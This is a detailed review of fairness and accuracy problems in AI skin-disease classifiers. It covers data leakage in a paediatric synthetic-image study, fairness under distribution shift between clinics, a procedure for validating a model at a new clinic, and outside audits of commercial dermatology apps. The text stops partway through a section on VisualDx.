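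Borghesi (2023), in *Aequitas. WP7. Health USE CASE HC1. DESC. v1.0*, published the photographs but put their number at about 300. The archives total about 15.5 GB, which works out to 52 MB per picture if there are 300 and 2 MB if there are 8,000. For phone photographs, 8,000 is more plausible, and "300" may refer to the children.

A second paper, *AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images* (Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues, 2026), gives ages and sexes for 200 of the children, of whom 64% are boys and 77% are five or younger. Neither paper compares the classifiers' performance by age or sex.

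### From 8,000 photographs to 330,000 crops

The researchers cut each photograph into small squares, called crops:

1. Slide a window of 256 × 256 pixels across the photograph.
2. Keep a crop if it contains enough diseased skin, according to an outline of the rash.
3. Where two crops overlap too much, keep the one with more diseased skin.
4. Discard crops with low contrast, which are often dark or blurred.

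This produced about 330,000 crops, according to slides by Bellatreccia, Borghesi and Calegari (2025). That is an average of 41 per photograph and 1,200 per child.

To label skin tone, the researchers blacked out the diseased skin in each crop and computed the ITA of the rest. They considered the usual ITA bands unsuitable for photographs with such varied lighting, so they modelled the distribution of ITA values as a sum of six bell curves (a Gaussian mixture). They named the curves from "dark" to "very light" and assigned each crop to the best-fitting one.

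A mixture of six curves produces six groups even if every child has light skin, and shadows can put a crop in a darker group. When the researchers looked through the photographs, they found brown or dark skin only in maculopapular exanthema (a rash of flat and raised spots), viral exanthema and scabies. Yet they report results for brown and dark skin in all nine conditions. In the other six, the crops labelled brown or dark presumably show lighter skin in poor light. One child can also belong to several groups, because each crop has its own label.

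### Synthetic images from 14 to 29 examples

The hospital had too few images to train a classifier, so the project turned to diffusion models (Zama, Borghesi and colleagues, 2024, *Perspectives and Challenges of Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Dermatology*). *Generation of Clinical Skin Images with Pathology with Scarce Data* (Borghesi and Calegari, 2024) presents an early generator trained on a few hundred samples.

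The later generator had even less training data, since each condition had at most four or five children with dark skin. The researchers picked three or four crops per child and built six training sets of 14 to 29 images each, one for brown skin and one for dark skin in each of the three conditions.

They then used DreamBooth to adapt Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to each set. DreamBooth trains the generator to associate the example images with a made-up word, so that a prompt containing that word produces similar images. The researchers tried four learning rates, four training lengths and two prompts for each set, and chose the best versions by eye, looking for variety, realistic skin and similarity to the real images. Computer scientists reviewed the generated images, and a review by dermatologists was still to come in 2026.

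The researchers compared three amounts of synthetic data. In an invented example, the four lighter skin tones have 2,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 cropped images of scabies.

| Amount | Rule for brown and for dark skin | Crops of each in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AugMin | Match the smallest lighter group | 2,000 |
| AugBalanced | Make up one sixth of the condition's crops | 4,250 |
| AugMax | Match the largest lighter group | 6,000 |

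The other six conditions received no synthetic images. The validation and test sets contained only real ones.

### Accuracy before and after

One classifier was a small network with about 4 million parameters, trained from scratch. The other was a Swin Transformer, a larger network pretrained on everyday photographs and skin cancer images. Neither received skin tone as an input. The table shows accuracy in percent.

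| Classifier and group | No synthetic images | AugMin | AugBalanced | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, all | 77.0 | 80.3 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Small network, dark skin | 78.4 | 81.6 | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| Small network, light skin | 76.5 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| Swin, all | 91.3 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Swin, dark skin | 90.8 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
| Swin, light skin | 90.3 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |

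The small network improved at least as much on light skin, which had no synthetic images, as on dark skin. It also improved on most of the conditions without synthetic images. Bellatreccia and colleagues suggest that the extra images made it less prone to overfitting. The improvement may instead have come from the additional training steps that a larger training set gave the network. Adding the same number of rotated or recoloured real crops would have tested whether synthetic dark skin mattered.

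The Swin Transformer did not improve overall with AugMax. Its accuracy rose by 0.7 points on dark skin and fell by 2.2 points on light skin.

### How the fairness ratios moved

To measure fairness, the researchers combined brown and dark skin into a darker group and the other four tones into a lighter one. For each condition, they calculated disparate impact by dividing the darker group's flag rate by the lighter group's, so values can exceed 1. They considered values from 0.8 to 1.25 fair. For the equalised odds ratio, they divided the lower of the two groups' true positive rates by the higher, did the same for false positive rates, and took the smaller result. They considered a ratio of 0.8 or more fair.

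Each cell gives the value without synthetic images, with AugMin and with AugMax.

| Condition | Small network, disparate impact | Small network, equalised odds | Swin, disparate impact | Swin, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-induced exanthema | 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.78, 0.93, 0.76 | 1.01, 1.01, 0.94 | 0.72, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Maculopapular exanthema | 1.35, 1.44, 1.44 | 0.85, 0.81, 0.86 | 1.36, 1.28, 1.52 | 0.74, 0.93, 0.56 |
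| Morbilliform exanthema | 1.32, 1.26, 1.19 | 0.55, 0.68, 0.71 | 1.21, 1.17, 1.21 | 0.76, 0.91, 0.77 |
| Polymorphous exanthema | 0.85, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.63, 0.65, 0.61 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.54, 0.79 |
| Viral exanthema | 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.76 |
| Hives | 0.93, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.86, 0.97, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.78, 0.93 |
| Lice | 0.74, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.81, 0.73 | 0.78, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.88, 0.43 |
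| Scabies | 1.46, 1.44, 1.35 | 0.67, 0.68, 0.91 | 1.23, 1.28, 1.32 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.91 |
| Chickenpox | 0.76, 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.71, 0.73 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.42 |

Disparate impact barely changed for most conditions, and differences in prevalence explain at least one of the values outside the "fair" range. For maculopapular exanthema, the original Swin Transformer had almost the same sensitivity in both groups (88.4% and 88.6%) and the same F1. The disparate impact of 1.36 therefore mostly reflects that this condition was more common among the darker group's crops.

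The equalised odds ratio changed more, but not consistently. For the Swin Transformer, the number of conditions with a ratio of at least 0.8 rose from one to five with AugMin, but only to two with AugMax. According to the slides, 17 of 27 fairness values improved for the small network and 15 of 27 for the Swin Transformer. If each value were equally likely to rise or fall, 17 or more would improve about one time in eight.

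The largest change was for scabies, where the Swin Transformer's ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.91. Sensitivity contributed little, as before AugMax it was already 82% in the darker group and 89% in the lighter one, a ratio of 0.92. The low original ratio must have come from false positives. Sensitivity and F1 together imply that at most about 1% of the original scabies predictions were wrong in the darker group, compared with about 3% in the lighter group. With AugMax, about 3% were wrong in both. The ratio improved largely because the darker group got more false positives, although its sensitivity also rose to 86%.

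### The same children in training and testing

The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the crops to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. A child with 1,200 crops would have about 720 in the training set and 240 in the test set, so almost all the test crops came from children who also had crops in the training set.

Bellatreccia and colleagues noticed the problem when the small network recognised maculopapular exanthema better in the darker group (57.7%) than in the lighter one (49.0%). Only one child with this condition had dark skin, and that child's crops were in all three sets. The researchers expected much lower accuracy on other dark-skinned children.

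This leak affects more than the overall accuracy:

- It can hide a fairness gap. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of crops from familiar children in both groups, but 70% from new children with light skin and 45% from new children with dark skin. The leaky test shows no gap, although the gap for new patients is 25 points.
- It makes the two classifiers hard to compare. Part of the Swin Transformer's 14-point lead may come from a better memory for individual children.
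- It affects the choice of settings. The validation set contained the same children, so it also rewarded memorisation.
- It can exaggerate the benefit of synthetic images. The generator learned from children who were also in the test set, so its images gave the classifier more practice on those children.

The generator's training set for dark skin with maculopapular exanthema adds to this concern. It had at least 14 images, but the researchers counted only one such child and planned to use three or four crops per child. Either nearly all the images show the same child, or the researchers defined dark skin differently for the count and the training set.

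The 2026 paper repeated the Swin experiment with five-fold cross-validation, and the scabies ratio again rose, from 0.18 to 0.89. The researchers still split the data by crop, so every fold had the same leak and the result does not confirm the improvement. They considered a split by patient infeasible with so few dark-skinned children. When they tried splitting by patient without balancing the conditions, the results varied widely.

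Bellatreccia and colleagues argue that the comparison still provides evidence about the direction of the effect, even if the accuracy figures are unreliable. That would hold if the leak inflated every version's accuracy equally, which is unlikely when the synthetic images come from children in the test set. The researchers caution that their results do not support clinical use.

### What AEQUITAS reports

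The project's own account is more positive. AEQUITAS reports that synthetic images improved disparate impact for every condition without reducing accuracy. The table compares its figures with those in the two papers.

| | The two papers | AEQUITAS |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact before | 0.72 to 1.46 | About 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Disparate impact after | 0.69 to 1.52 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Group with lower accuracy before | Lighter (small network); almost equal (Swin) | Darker |
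| Accuracy | 77% to 82% (small network); 89% to 91% (Swin) | Above 85% |
| Images | About 8,000 | About 300 |

The accuracy figure fits the Swin Transformer, but the disparate impact figures fit neither classifier. Dividing the smaller share by the larger for every condition would not explain the difference, because the lowest starting value in the papers would still be 0.68. AEQUITAS may have grouped skin tones differently or used other test images, but its summary specifies neither the grouping nor the images.

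AEQUITAS also ran stress tests with different shares of dark-skin images. Disparate impact fell below 0.6 when dark skin was severely underrepresented and was 0.9 to 1.0 when the data were balanced. Performance became slightly less stable when synthetic images made up more than 60% of the training set, and the fairness gains faded when the minority share fell below about 5%.

The 60% limit probably comes from experiments outside the two papers. Even with AugMax, synthetic images can make up at most two thirds of one condition's crops, and six of the nine conditions received none. AEQUITAS does not say whether the 5% limit refers to crops, photographs or children. If it refers to children, the limit would be about 14 of the 273. The hospital's data may be close to this limit, with at most 15 dark-skinned children across the three conditions.

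AEQUITAS does not discuss the leak in this account. If its tests used the same split by crop, both limits could differ for new patients.

### Repeating the study with the same children

The photographs are available under an open licence, and Bellatreccia and colleagues have published their code. Bellatreccia (2025), in *Bias Mitigation in Skin Disease Classification*, a master's thesis, covers the same method. Other researchers could repeat the study as follows:

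1. Link every photograph to a child. If the public files lack patient numbers, the hospital would need to supply anonymous ones.
2. Have clinicians assign one skin tone to each child, using the best-lit photographs of healthy skin.
3. Divide the children into five groups of about 55 for cross-validation, spreading each condition and skin tone as evenly as possible.
4. Within each round, train the generator and choose all settings using only the training children.
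5. Compare synthetic images with the same number of ordinary altered copies of real crops, and with no extra images.
6. Average the predictions from all of a child's crops into one diagnosis, and count children instead of crops.
7. Repeat the original split by crop with the same classifier. The difference in accuracy shows how much the leak inflated the results.

With 273 children and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large leak. The results for dark-skinned children would be much less certain. If the classifier correctly diagnosed 12 of 15, the 95% interval would be 55% to 93%.

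For maculopapular exanthema, even this test is impossible because the dataset has only one dark-skinned child with the condition. The test requires at least one such child in the training group, for the generator to learn from, and another in the test group. To study the condition on dark skin, the hospital would need photographs of more dark-skinned children who have it.

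## Moving the model to another clinic

A classifier that performs well in careful testing at one hospital can still fail at another, where patients may be older, have different diseases or send photographs taken with different cameras. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. It can create a fairness gap that did not exist where developers trained the model.

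### An age gap that appeared in Colombia

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a classifier for 26 common skin conditions plus an "other" category. They used 12,024 adult cases from a US service that sends photographs to remote dermatologists. For each case, the classifier received one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. They trained ten copies from different random seeds and tested them on 1,924 other US cases, 1,843 cases from Colombia, and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

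The table shows average top-3 accuracy, with the number of patients in brackets.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% (563) | 81.9% (314) | 87.5% (1,434) |
| 30–44 | 88.4% (548) | 80.2% (340) | 77.6% (4,365) |
| 45–64 | 88.9% (619) | 74.7% (419) | 68.4% (8,355) |
| 65–89 | 87.8% (194) | 69.0% (226) | 66.2% (7,401) |
| Largest gap | 1.05 points | 12.86 points | 21.3 points |

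A developer who saw only the US results could reasonably have called the model fair by age. The model did best on the 544 children in the Colombian data (85.3%), although it was trained only on adults. The gap between men and women was only about 1 point in both the United States and Colombia.

The numbers of older patients are modest. Allowing for patient sampling, the 95% interval for the age gap is about 5 to 20 points in Colombia and about −4 to 6 points in the US. The gap in Colombia is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

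Yang and colleagues give a formula that splits such a gap into its parts:

gap at the new site = gap at home + fall in the worse-served group − fall in the better-served group

For the youngest and oldest adults in Colombia, the gap is 0.7 + 18.9 − 6.7 = 12.9 points. Almost all of it arose because the model's performance fell more for older patients after the move.

### What a new site can change

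To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Age and sex have an arrow to the condition, because some diseases are more common at some ages. They also have an arrow to the image, because older skin looks different. The condition has an arrow to the image as well. The site can add an arrow to any of the three:

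- In a demographic shift, the site changes the patients' ages or sexes.
- In a label shift, patients of the same age and sex have different recorded conditions. The diseases themselves may differ in frequency (prevalence shift), or doctors may diagnose them differently (annotation shift). Biopsies confirmed some of the Australian diagnoses, for example, while clinicians had assigned the US ones.
- In a covariate shift, the images differ even among patients with the same condition, age and sex, for instance because of another camera.

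A compound shift combines several of these. Ktena and colleagues note that their dermatology datasets, too, could differ in patients, conditions and image capture at once.

A raw comparison of two clinics cannot separate the shifts, because older patients bring different diseases with them. Schrouff and colleagues therefore tested one variable at a time:

1. Choose a variable, such as the condition, and list its causes in the graph, here age and sex.
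2. Train a simple model to predict from these causes which site a patient came from.
3. Use its predictions to weight the patients, so that both sites have the same weighted mix of ages and sexes.
4. Compare the weighted average of the variable at the two sites, and repeat this on many random resamples of the data.

Suppose that at both clinics 1% of patients under 60 and 11% of older patients have actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. If 20% of patients at the home clinic and 40% at the new clinic are in the older group, 3% of patients at the home clinic and 5% at the new clinic have the condition. Weighting the two age groups equally gives 6% at both clinics. The overall rates differ only because the new clinic has a larger share of older patients.

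Images have too many pixels to compare directly, so the researchers compared the outputs of a classifier trained on the US data instead. The test can therefore miss differences in the images that don't change these outputs. They checked the method by comparing the US data with itself, which gave false alarms in roughly 2% to 8.5% of tests, close to the intended 5%. When they removed younger acne patients to make the acne group about ten years older, the tests correctly flagged age and acne but not the images.

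### All three changed

The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. After weighting for age and sex, three of the 27 conditions differed significantly in frequency. Images of patients with the same condition, age and sex also differed between the two groups, but on only one of the classifier's outputs.

In the Australian data, 25 conditions and 21 outputs differed. Skin cancer clinics see different patients, but this dataset was also almost 12 times as large as the Colombian one, so the tests could detect smaller differences. The 24 conditions without a significant difference in Colombia may therefore have differed too.

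The number of cases falls quickly within subgroups. Schrouff and colleagues illustrated the shifts with women over 65, who accounted for 409 US cases and 128 Colombian ones. Of these, 61 US cases and 18 Colombian ones were seborrhoeic keratoses. The median number of photographs per case was three in the United States and five in Colombia. Eighteen cases are enough to notice such a difference but too few to judge the classifier. If it were right in 12 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be 44% to 84%.

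The tests show which variables changed, but not how much of the age gap each change caused. The mix of conditions cannot be the only cause, because gaps also changed within single conditions. For seborrhoeic keratosis, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 4 points in the United States and 32 points in Australia, where the model was more accurate for older patients.

### Which fairness measures carry over

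Each fairness measure stays the same at a new site only under certain conditions. Schrouff and colleagues list three:

- The error rate for patients with given inputs carries over if patients with the same images, age and sex are equally likely to have each condition at both sites.
- The demographic parity gap carries over if, within each subgroup, the inputs have the same distribution at both sites.
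- The equalised odds gap carries over if the inputs have the same distribution among patients of the same subgroup with the same condition.

Applied to the causal graph, for a model that receives age and sex, the conditions give this result:

| Measure | Only ages and sexes change | Only the condition mix changes | Only the images change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate for given inputs | Carries over | May change | May change |
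| Demographic parity gap | Carries over | May change | May change |
| Equalised odds gap | Carries over | Carries over | May change |

Equalised odds are the most robust of the three, but broad categories weaken this advantage. The category "other" might contain mostly rare rashes at one clinic and mostly infections at the next, so its images would differ even if both clinics used the same cameras.

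In Colombia all three kinds of shift were present, so none of the measures had a guarantee. Making the training data more varied by adding the Australian cases only reduced the age gap in top-1 accuracy in Colombia from 11.5 to 11.4 points.

Schrouff and colleagues also tried to correct an age gap at the original site and apply the correction at a new one, but they used intensive-care records, not skin images. Their model predicted which patients would stay longer than three days. Adjusting its predictions for equalised odds cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units where they had trained the model. In heart units, the gap rose from 7 points to 11.4. A skin classifier could behave differently, but the result is a reason to test any correction again at the new clinic.

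### Fair at home, unfair elsewhere

Yang and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale, training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and testing them on five other datasets. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

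A developer who has no data from the new site must choose a model without it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose. They first discarded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best standard model. Among the rest, choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site.

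The evidence for this rule is weaker than its published p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. The study compared the rules in 42 settings, too few to produce such a small p-value, so the calculation presumably treated 1,000 random resamples as independent results. Yang and colleagues also tested skin images only from the ISIC archive, the same source as the training data, where the gaps were already below 2%. Their advice on choosing a model for a new site is therefore untested for skin conditions.

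In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that removing demographic information cannot help if the new patients resemble the training patients in every respect. An ideal standard model uses this information only if it improves predictions, so removing it either changes nothing or reduces accuracy. Removal can help only if the training data contain a misleading link that is absent at the new clinic.

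Jones and colleagues then tested this case on five medical datasets, including HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k. They disadvantaged one group in the training data by removing cases, altering images or changing labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Adversarial training helped that group only when they had altered the images, and only in datasets where a network could easily tell the groups apart. When the groups were hard to tell apart, the models did worse on both. The same may happen with sex in dermoscopic images, because the networks of Raumanns and colleagues predicted it poorly.

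*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* shows that removing all group information forces a model to flag both groups at the same rate, which causes errors when prevalence differs between them. If 2% of younger patients and 10% of older ones have cancer, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 8 percentage points. The flag rates also don't stay equal when the model moves to another clinic. In an experiment with tabular data, the gap in flag rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19 as the groups' prevalences moved apart. When the researchers removed group information only among people with the same outcome, the equalised odds gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.05.

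A developer who follows the advice of Yang and colleagues should measure how well the model's features predict age or sex among patients with the same condition. The result can help the developer choose between models of similar accuracy, but it cannot replace a test at the new clinic.

### Skin classifiers at other sites

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025) tested a model for 419 conditions, trained on 41,290 cases, on new cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Top-3 accuracy was 83% on held-out data from the original sources, but 74% on photographs taken by the new clinics' staff and 71% on those taken by patients. Resampling the new cases to match the original mix of conditions raised accuracy to 84% on staff photographs and 79% on patient photographs.

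Errors were associated with the type of condition but not with age, sex or skin type. For skin type, this is weak evidence of equal performance, because only 63 patients had a recorded type of V or VI and 536 had no recorded type.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* tested a larger change in diseases. A network trained on skin cancer images reached a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on eight classes of growths. It reached 0.21 on seven broad categories in SCIN, which mostly shows rashes and other non-cancerous conditions, even with a new last layer trained on SCIN images. Random guessing would give 0.14. The same network's skin-tone gap on DDI was 0.14.

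These figures come from different tasks, so they do not measure exactly how much more the diseases matter. The skin-tone estimate is also imprecise (95% interval 0.03 to 0.28) because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. But the drop was smaller for two encoders pretrained on a wide range of skin conditions, from 0.52 to about 0.35. This supports the view that unfamiliar diseases caused much of the drop.

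Models also performed worse in other tests, including the external tests by Raumanns and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses* (2026), a review of tools for fungal skin infections, found only two algorithms that researchers had re-tested on new populations, and both did worse there. Nearly half of the studies it reviewed did not report their patients' demographics.

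### Recalibrating and retraining

If only the condition mix has changed, the clinic can correct the probabilities without retraining. Let h(k) be the share of patients with condition k in the training data and q(k) the share at the new clinic. The corrected probability is proportional to:

p(k) × q(k)/h(k)

Suppose the model gives eczema a probability of 0.8 and ringworm 0.2. In the training data, 40% of patients had eczema and 10% had ringworm, but at the new clinic each accounts for 20%. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of the new share to the old gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for eczema and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for ringworm, so after rescaling both have a probability of 0.5. If prevalence also differs by age, the correction should use separate shares for each age group.

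The Bay Area study compared a related form of recalibration with several kinds of retraining. The table shows top-3 accuracy on 1,740 cases not used for recalibration or retraining.

| Change to the model | Staff photographs | Patient photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibration with a fifth of the local cases | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retraining on the original images, redrawn to match the local mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
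| Retraining with a random fifth of the local cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retraining with a fifth of the local cases, favouring unfamiliar conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Retraining only the last layer in the same way, then recalibrating | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 5 points, so small differences between rows mean little. The results still suggest that a clinic should label local examples of unfamiliar conditions first, and that retraining the last layer may be enough. A fifth of the local cases is about 450 patients.

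*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* suggests that far fewer labelled images might be enough. With only ten for each of seven categories, a pretrained dermatology encoder did at least as well as with the full training set. But its balanced accuracy was only 0.41, too low to rely on in a clinic.

Neither approach is designed to improve fairness. In the Bay Area study, retraining did not change the model's performance across demographic groups, so a model that performs worse for some age groups at a clinic may still do so after retraining.

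### A procedure for a new clinic

Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model may be used, and first running it without influencing care. A clinic could do this as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred consecutive patients, so that the sample reflects the clinic's real mix. Record age, sex, skin tone, camera and number of photographs. Dermatologists should diagnose each case without seeing the model's answer, with biopsies for suspected cancers.
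2. Add patients from small subgroups and patients with rare, dangerous conditions. Mark these cases so that they do not distort estimates of the clinic's mix.
3. Set aside most of the patients as a final test set. Use the others for recalibration or retraining.
4. Compare the clinic with the training data in order: first ages and sexes, then conditions within each age and sex group, then images of the same condition within each group.
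5. Measure performance in every subgroup and use the formula above to see which group lost most.
6. Weight the local cases to match the original condition mix. If the gap disappears, the mix explains it. If it remains, check the photographs and the diagnoses.
7. Make the change that fits the cause, then measure every subgroup on the final test set.

| What the clinic finds | What to do |
|---|---|
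| Only ages or sexes differ, and every subgroup meets the minimum | Use the model unchanged |
| Familiar conditions occur at different rates | Recalibrate and check the thresholds |
| Common local conditions were rare in training | Add local examples and retrain the last layer |
| The same conditions are harder to recognise in local photographs | Improve the photographs, then retrain with local images if needed |
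| Local doctors use different diagnostic standards | Rediagnose a sample to one standard before changing the model |
| A common or dangerous local condition is missing from the model's list | Decline to use the model until developers add it |
| A subgroup remains below the minimum | Decline to use the model for that subgroup |

Suppose the clinic requires a top-3 accuracy of at least 80% and the final test includes 120 patients over 65. If the model is right for 84 of them, its accuracy is 70%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 77%. The whole interval is below the minimum, so the clinic should not use the model for these patients. If the model is right for 92, the interval is 68% to 83%, which includes the minimum, so the clinic needs more cases before it can decide.

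Not using the model for one subgroup protects those patients from its errors, but they need an equally good alternative. Otherwise the clinic could create a new inequality, such as older patients waiting months for a dermatologist while younger ones get an answer the same day.

A clinic can also filter out individual images that look unlike the training data. But the filter can reject many images that a model trained on more data would classify correctly, as in the dark-skin test by Attia and Mukherjee. The clinic should therefore measure how often images from each subgroup are rejected, as well as the model's accuracy on the accepted images.

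## Auditing a tool in clinical use

Although a clinic that tests a classifier before adopting it can usually ask the manufacturer for help, researchers and journalists who want to check a tool already on sale often get none. They can still measure the tool's accuracy on a set of images, but they seldom have what they need to compare it across subgroups.

### What an outside auditor lacks

Manufacturers rarely publish their training images. If an auditor tests a tool on photographs from a public atlas, the tool may have been trained on the same photographs, which would make its accuracy look too high. Even the number of training images can be unclear. *Mole or cancer?* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish journalism organisation Civio, reports that Quantus Skin, a melanoma classifier, was trained on just over 56,000 public images. *Efficacy of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network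 System for Melanoma Diagnosis* (Martin-Gonzalez, Azcarraga and colleagues, 2022) gives the number as 37,688.

Public test images often lack the patient's age and sex. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) could not test the popular app Aysa because the app asks for age and symptoms, and the study's images came with neither. Missing ages can therefore prevent an audit of tools that use age.

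Anyone can buy and test a phone app, but testing a hospital system requires the hospital's permission and often the manufacturer's cooperation. Sometimes an auditor cannot find out which system to test. For example, Civio learned that the Spanish region of Asturias was about to try two dermatology systems, but their names were not public.

The software can also change during or after an audit. DERM, a British tool, triages skin lesions from dermoscopic images. The review *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* gives results for two versions of DERM at the same hospital. The earlier version found 133 of 140 melanomas with a specificity of 58.8%, and the later one found all 58 melanomas with a specificity of 80.9%, though the patients may have changed as well as the software. An audit that does not name the version it tested could be wrong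 about the tool a clinic uses today.

Manufacturers could fill some of these gaps. A 2024 review of dermatology apps, quoted in AJMC (2024), recommends that developers disclose at least their algorithms, datasets, supporting publications and handling of users' images. A fairness auditor would also need the version number and the results for each subgroup.

### Ten phone apps and 20 melanomas

Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) reviewed the early accuracy studies of phone apps for skin cancer in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* describes a 2022 test in which the apps were right only 59% of the time on average.

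Northwestern University published the largest recent audit on 1 December 2026. According to a Russian news report, *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), the researchers took two photographs of each of 193 patients with at least one confirmed skin lesion and ran them through ten apps available in April 2026. Sensitivity for cancers and precancers ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, and specificity from 0% to about 80%. Two apps reached a sensitivity of 90%, but neither also had high specificity.

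The apps' sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 0% to 100%. Two apps found every melanoma, but their specificity was at most 15%. In 1,000 lesions with 10 melanomas, such an app would raise at least 840 false alarms. A dermatologist who was not involved in the study told ABC News in *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) that one app missed all 20 melanomas.

Twenty cases are enough to reject that app, since the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 0% to 16%. They are too few to compare subgroups, and neither news report gives results by age, sex or skin tone. The researchers photographed real patients, so they could have recorded all three.

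Shah and Agarwal compared how four apps, including ChatGPT with the older model GPT-4o, performed across three skin-tone groups. They used 102 images from DDI, the Stanford collection of biopsied lesions, with 17 cancers and 17 harmless lesions in each group.

| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, all four apps | 34 of 136 | 30 of 136 | 25 of 136 |
| Sensitivity for cancer | 43% | 56% | 41% |

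Accuracy fell as skin got darker, but sensitivity was highest in the middle group, and the differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The four apps' 136 answers in each group come from only 34 images, so the evidence is weaker than 136 independent answers would be. The apps agreed with one another more on medium and dark skin than on light skin, but they were not more accurate. For example, three of the four mistook the same Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, for dark marks left by inflammation. A user who checks one app against another may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

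Another test of GPT-4o shows that a gap between skin types can look large when the sample is tiny. According to the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, the model's sensitivity for melanoma was 100% on skin types I and II, 29% on types III and IV, and 43% on types V and VI. The published confidence intervals fit 5 of 5, 2 of 7 and 3 of 7 melanomas detected.

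### Quantus Skin in the Basque Country

In 2022 the Basque health service awarded a €1.6 million contract for medical imaging algorithms to Transmural Biotech, the maker of Quantus Skin. General practitioners would send the hospital a picture of a suspicious lesion and the tool's estimate of its risk. The contract required sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%. Civio reconstructed the case from the contract, a freedom-of-information request, the region's public catalogue of algorithms and interviews, but did not test the software.

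The accuracy figures come from Martin-Gonzalez and colleagues, who tested the tool on 232 dermoscopic images from a Madrid hospital. According to Civio, the company provided funding and technical help. The tool found 38 of 55 melanomas, a sensitivity of 69%, and cleared 142 of 177 moles, a specificity of 80%. The 95% interval for sensitivity is 56% to 80%, so the tool clearly missed the contract's standard on these images. For specificity, the interval is 74% to 85%, and its upper end just reaches the standard. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same images they tested the tool on.

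A lower threshold would have found five more melanomas and raised seven more false alarms. Martin-Gonzalez and colleagues rejected it because of the extra referrals. Melanoma is much rarer in general practice than in this sample, so there would be more false alarms for each additional melanoma found, about 21 if 2% of the lesions were melanomas. The dermatologists whom Civio interviewed would still accept more false alarms, and one of them expects a sensitivity of at least 92%.

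The company's chief executive pointed Civio to negative predictive value instead, which is the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease. This measure is high whenever a disease is rare. If 2% of cases were melanomas, Quantus Skin would have a negative predictive value of 99.2%, but a tool that cleared everyone would have 98%. The chief executive also blamed the results on poor photographs, although dermatologists had taken them.

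The Madrid study included only white patients, so it did not test the tool on dark skin. The Basque Country has more than 60,000 residents from North and sub-Saharan Africa and nearly 164,000 from Latin America. The region's catalogue nevertheless lists the tool as needing no measures to promote equality. Martin-Gonzalez and colleagues recorded age and sex but published no accuracy figures by either. With melanomas from 30 women and 25 men, they could have detected only a gap between the sexes of about 35 percentage points or more.

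When Civio asked about the 85% requirement, the health service did not address it. It said it was still testing the tool and would decide based on the results.

### A claim of bias that the counts do not support

VisualDx is a commercial tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors. Cirone, Akrout and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Performance of VisualDx on Common Dermatologic Conditions*, tested it on 16 conditions. For each condition they chose ten photographs of skin types I to III and ten of types IV to VI, from DDI, online atlases and textbooks. They also darkened the light-skin photographs by computer to make a third group. The tool received the skin type and a description of the lesion with each photograph, but not the patient's age or sex.

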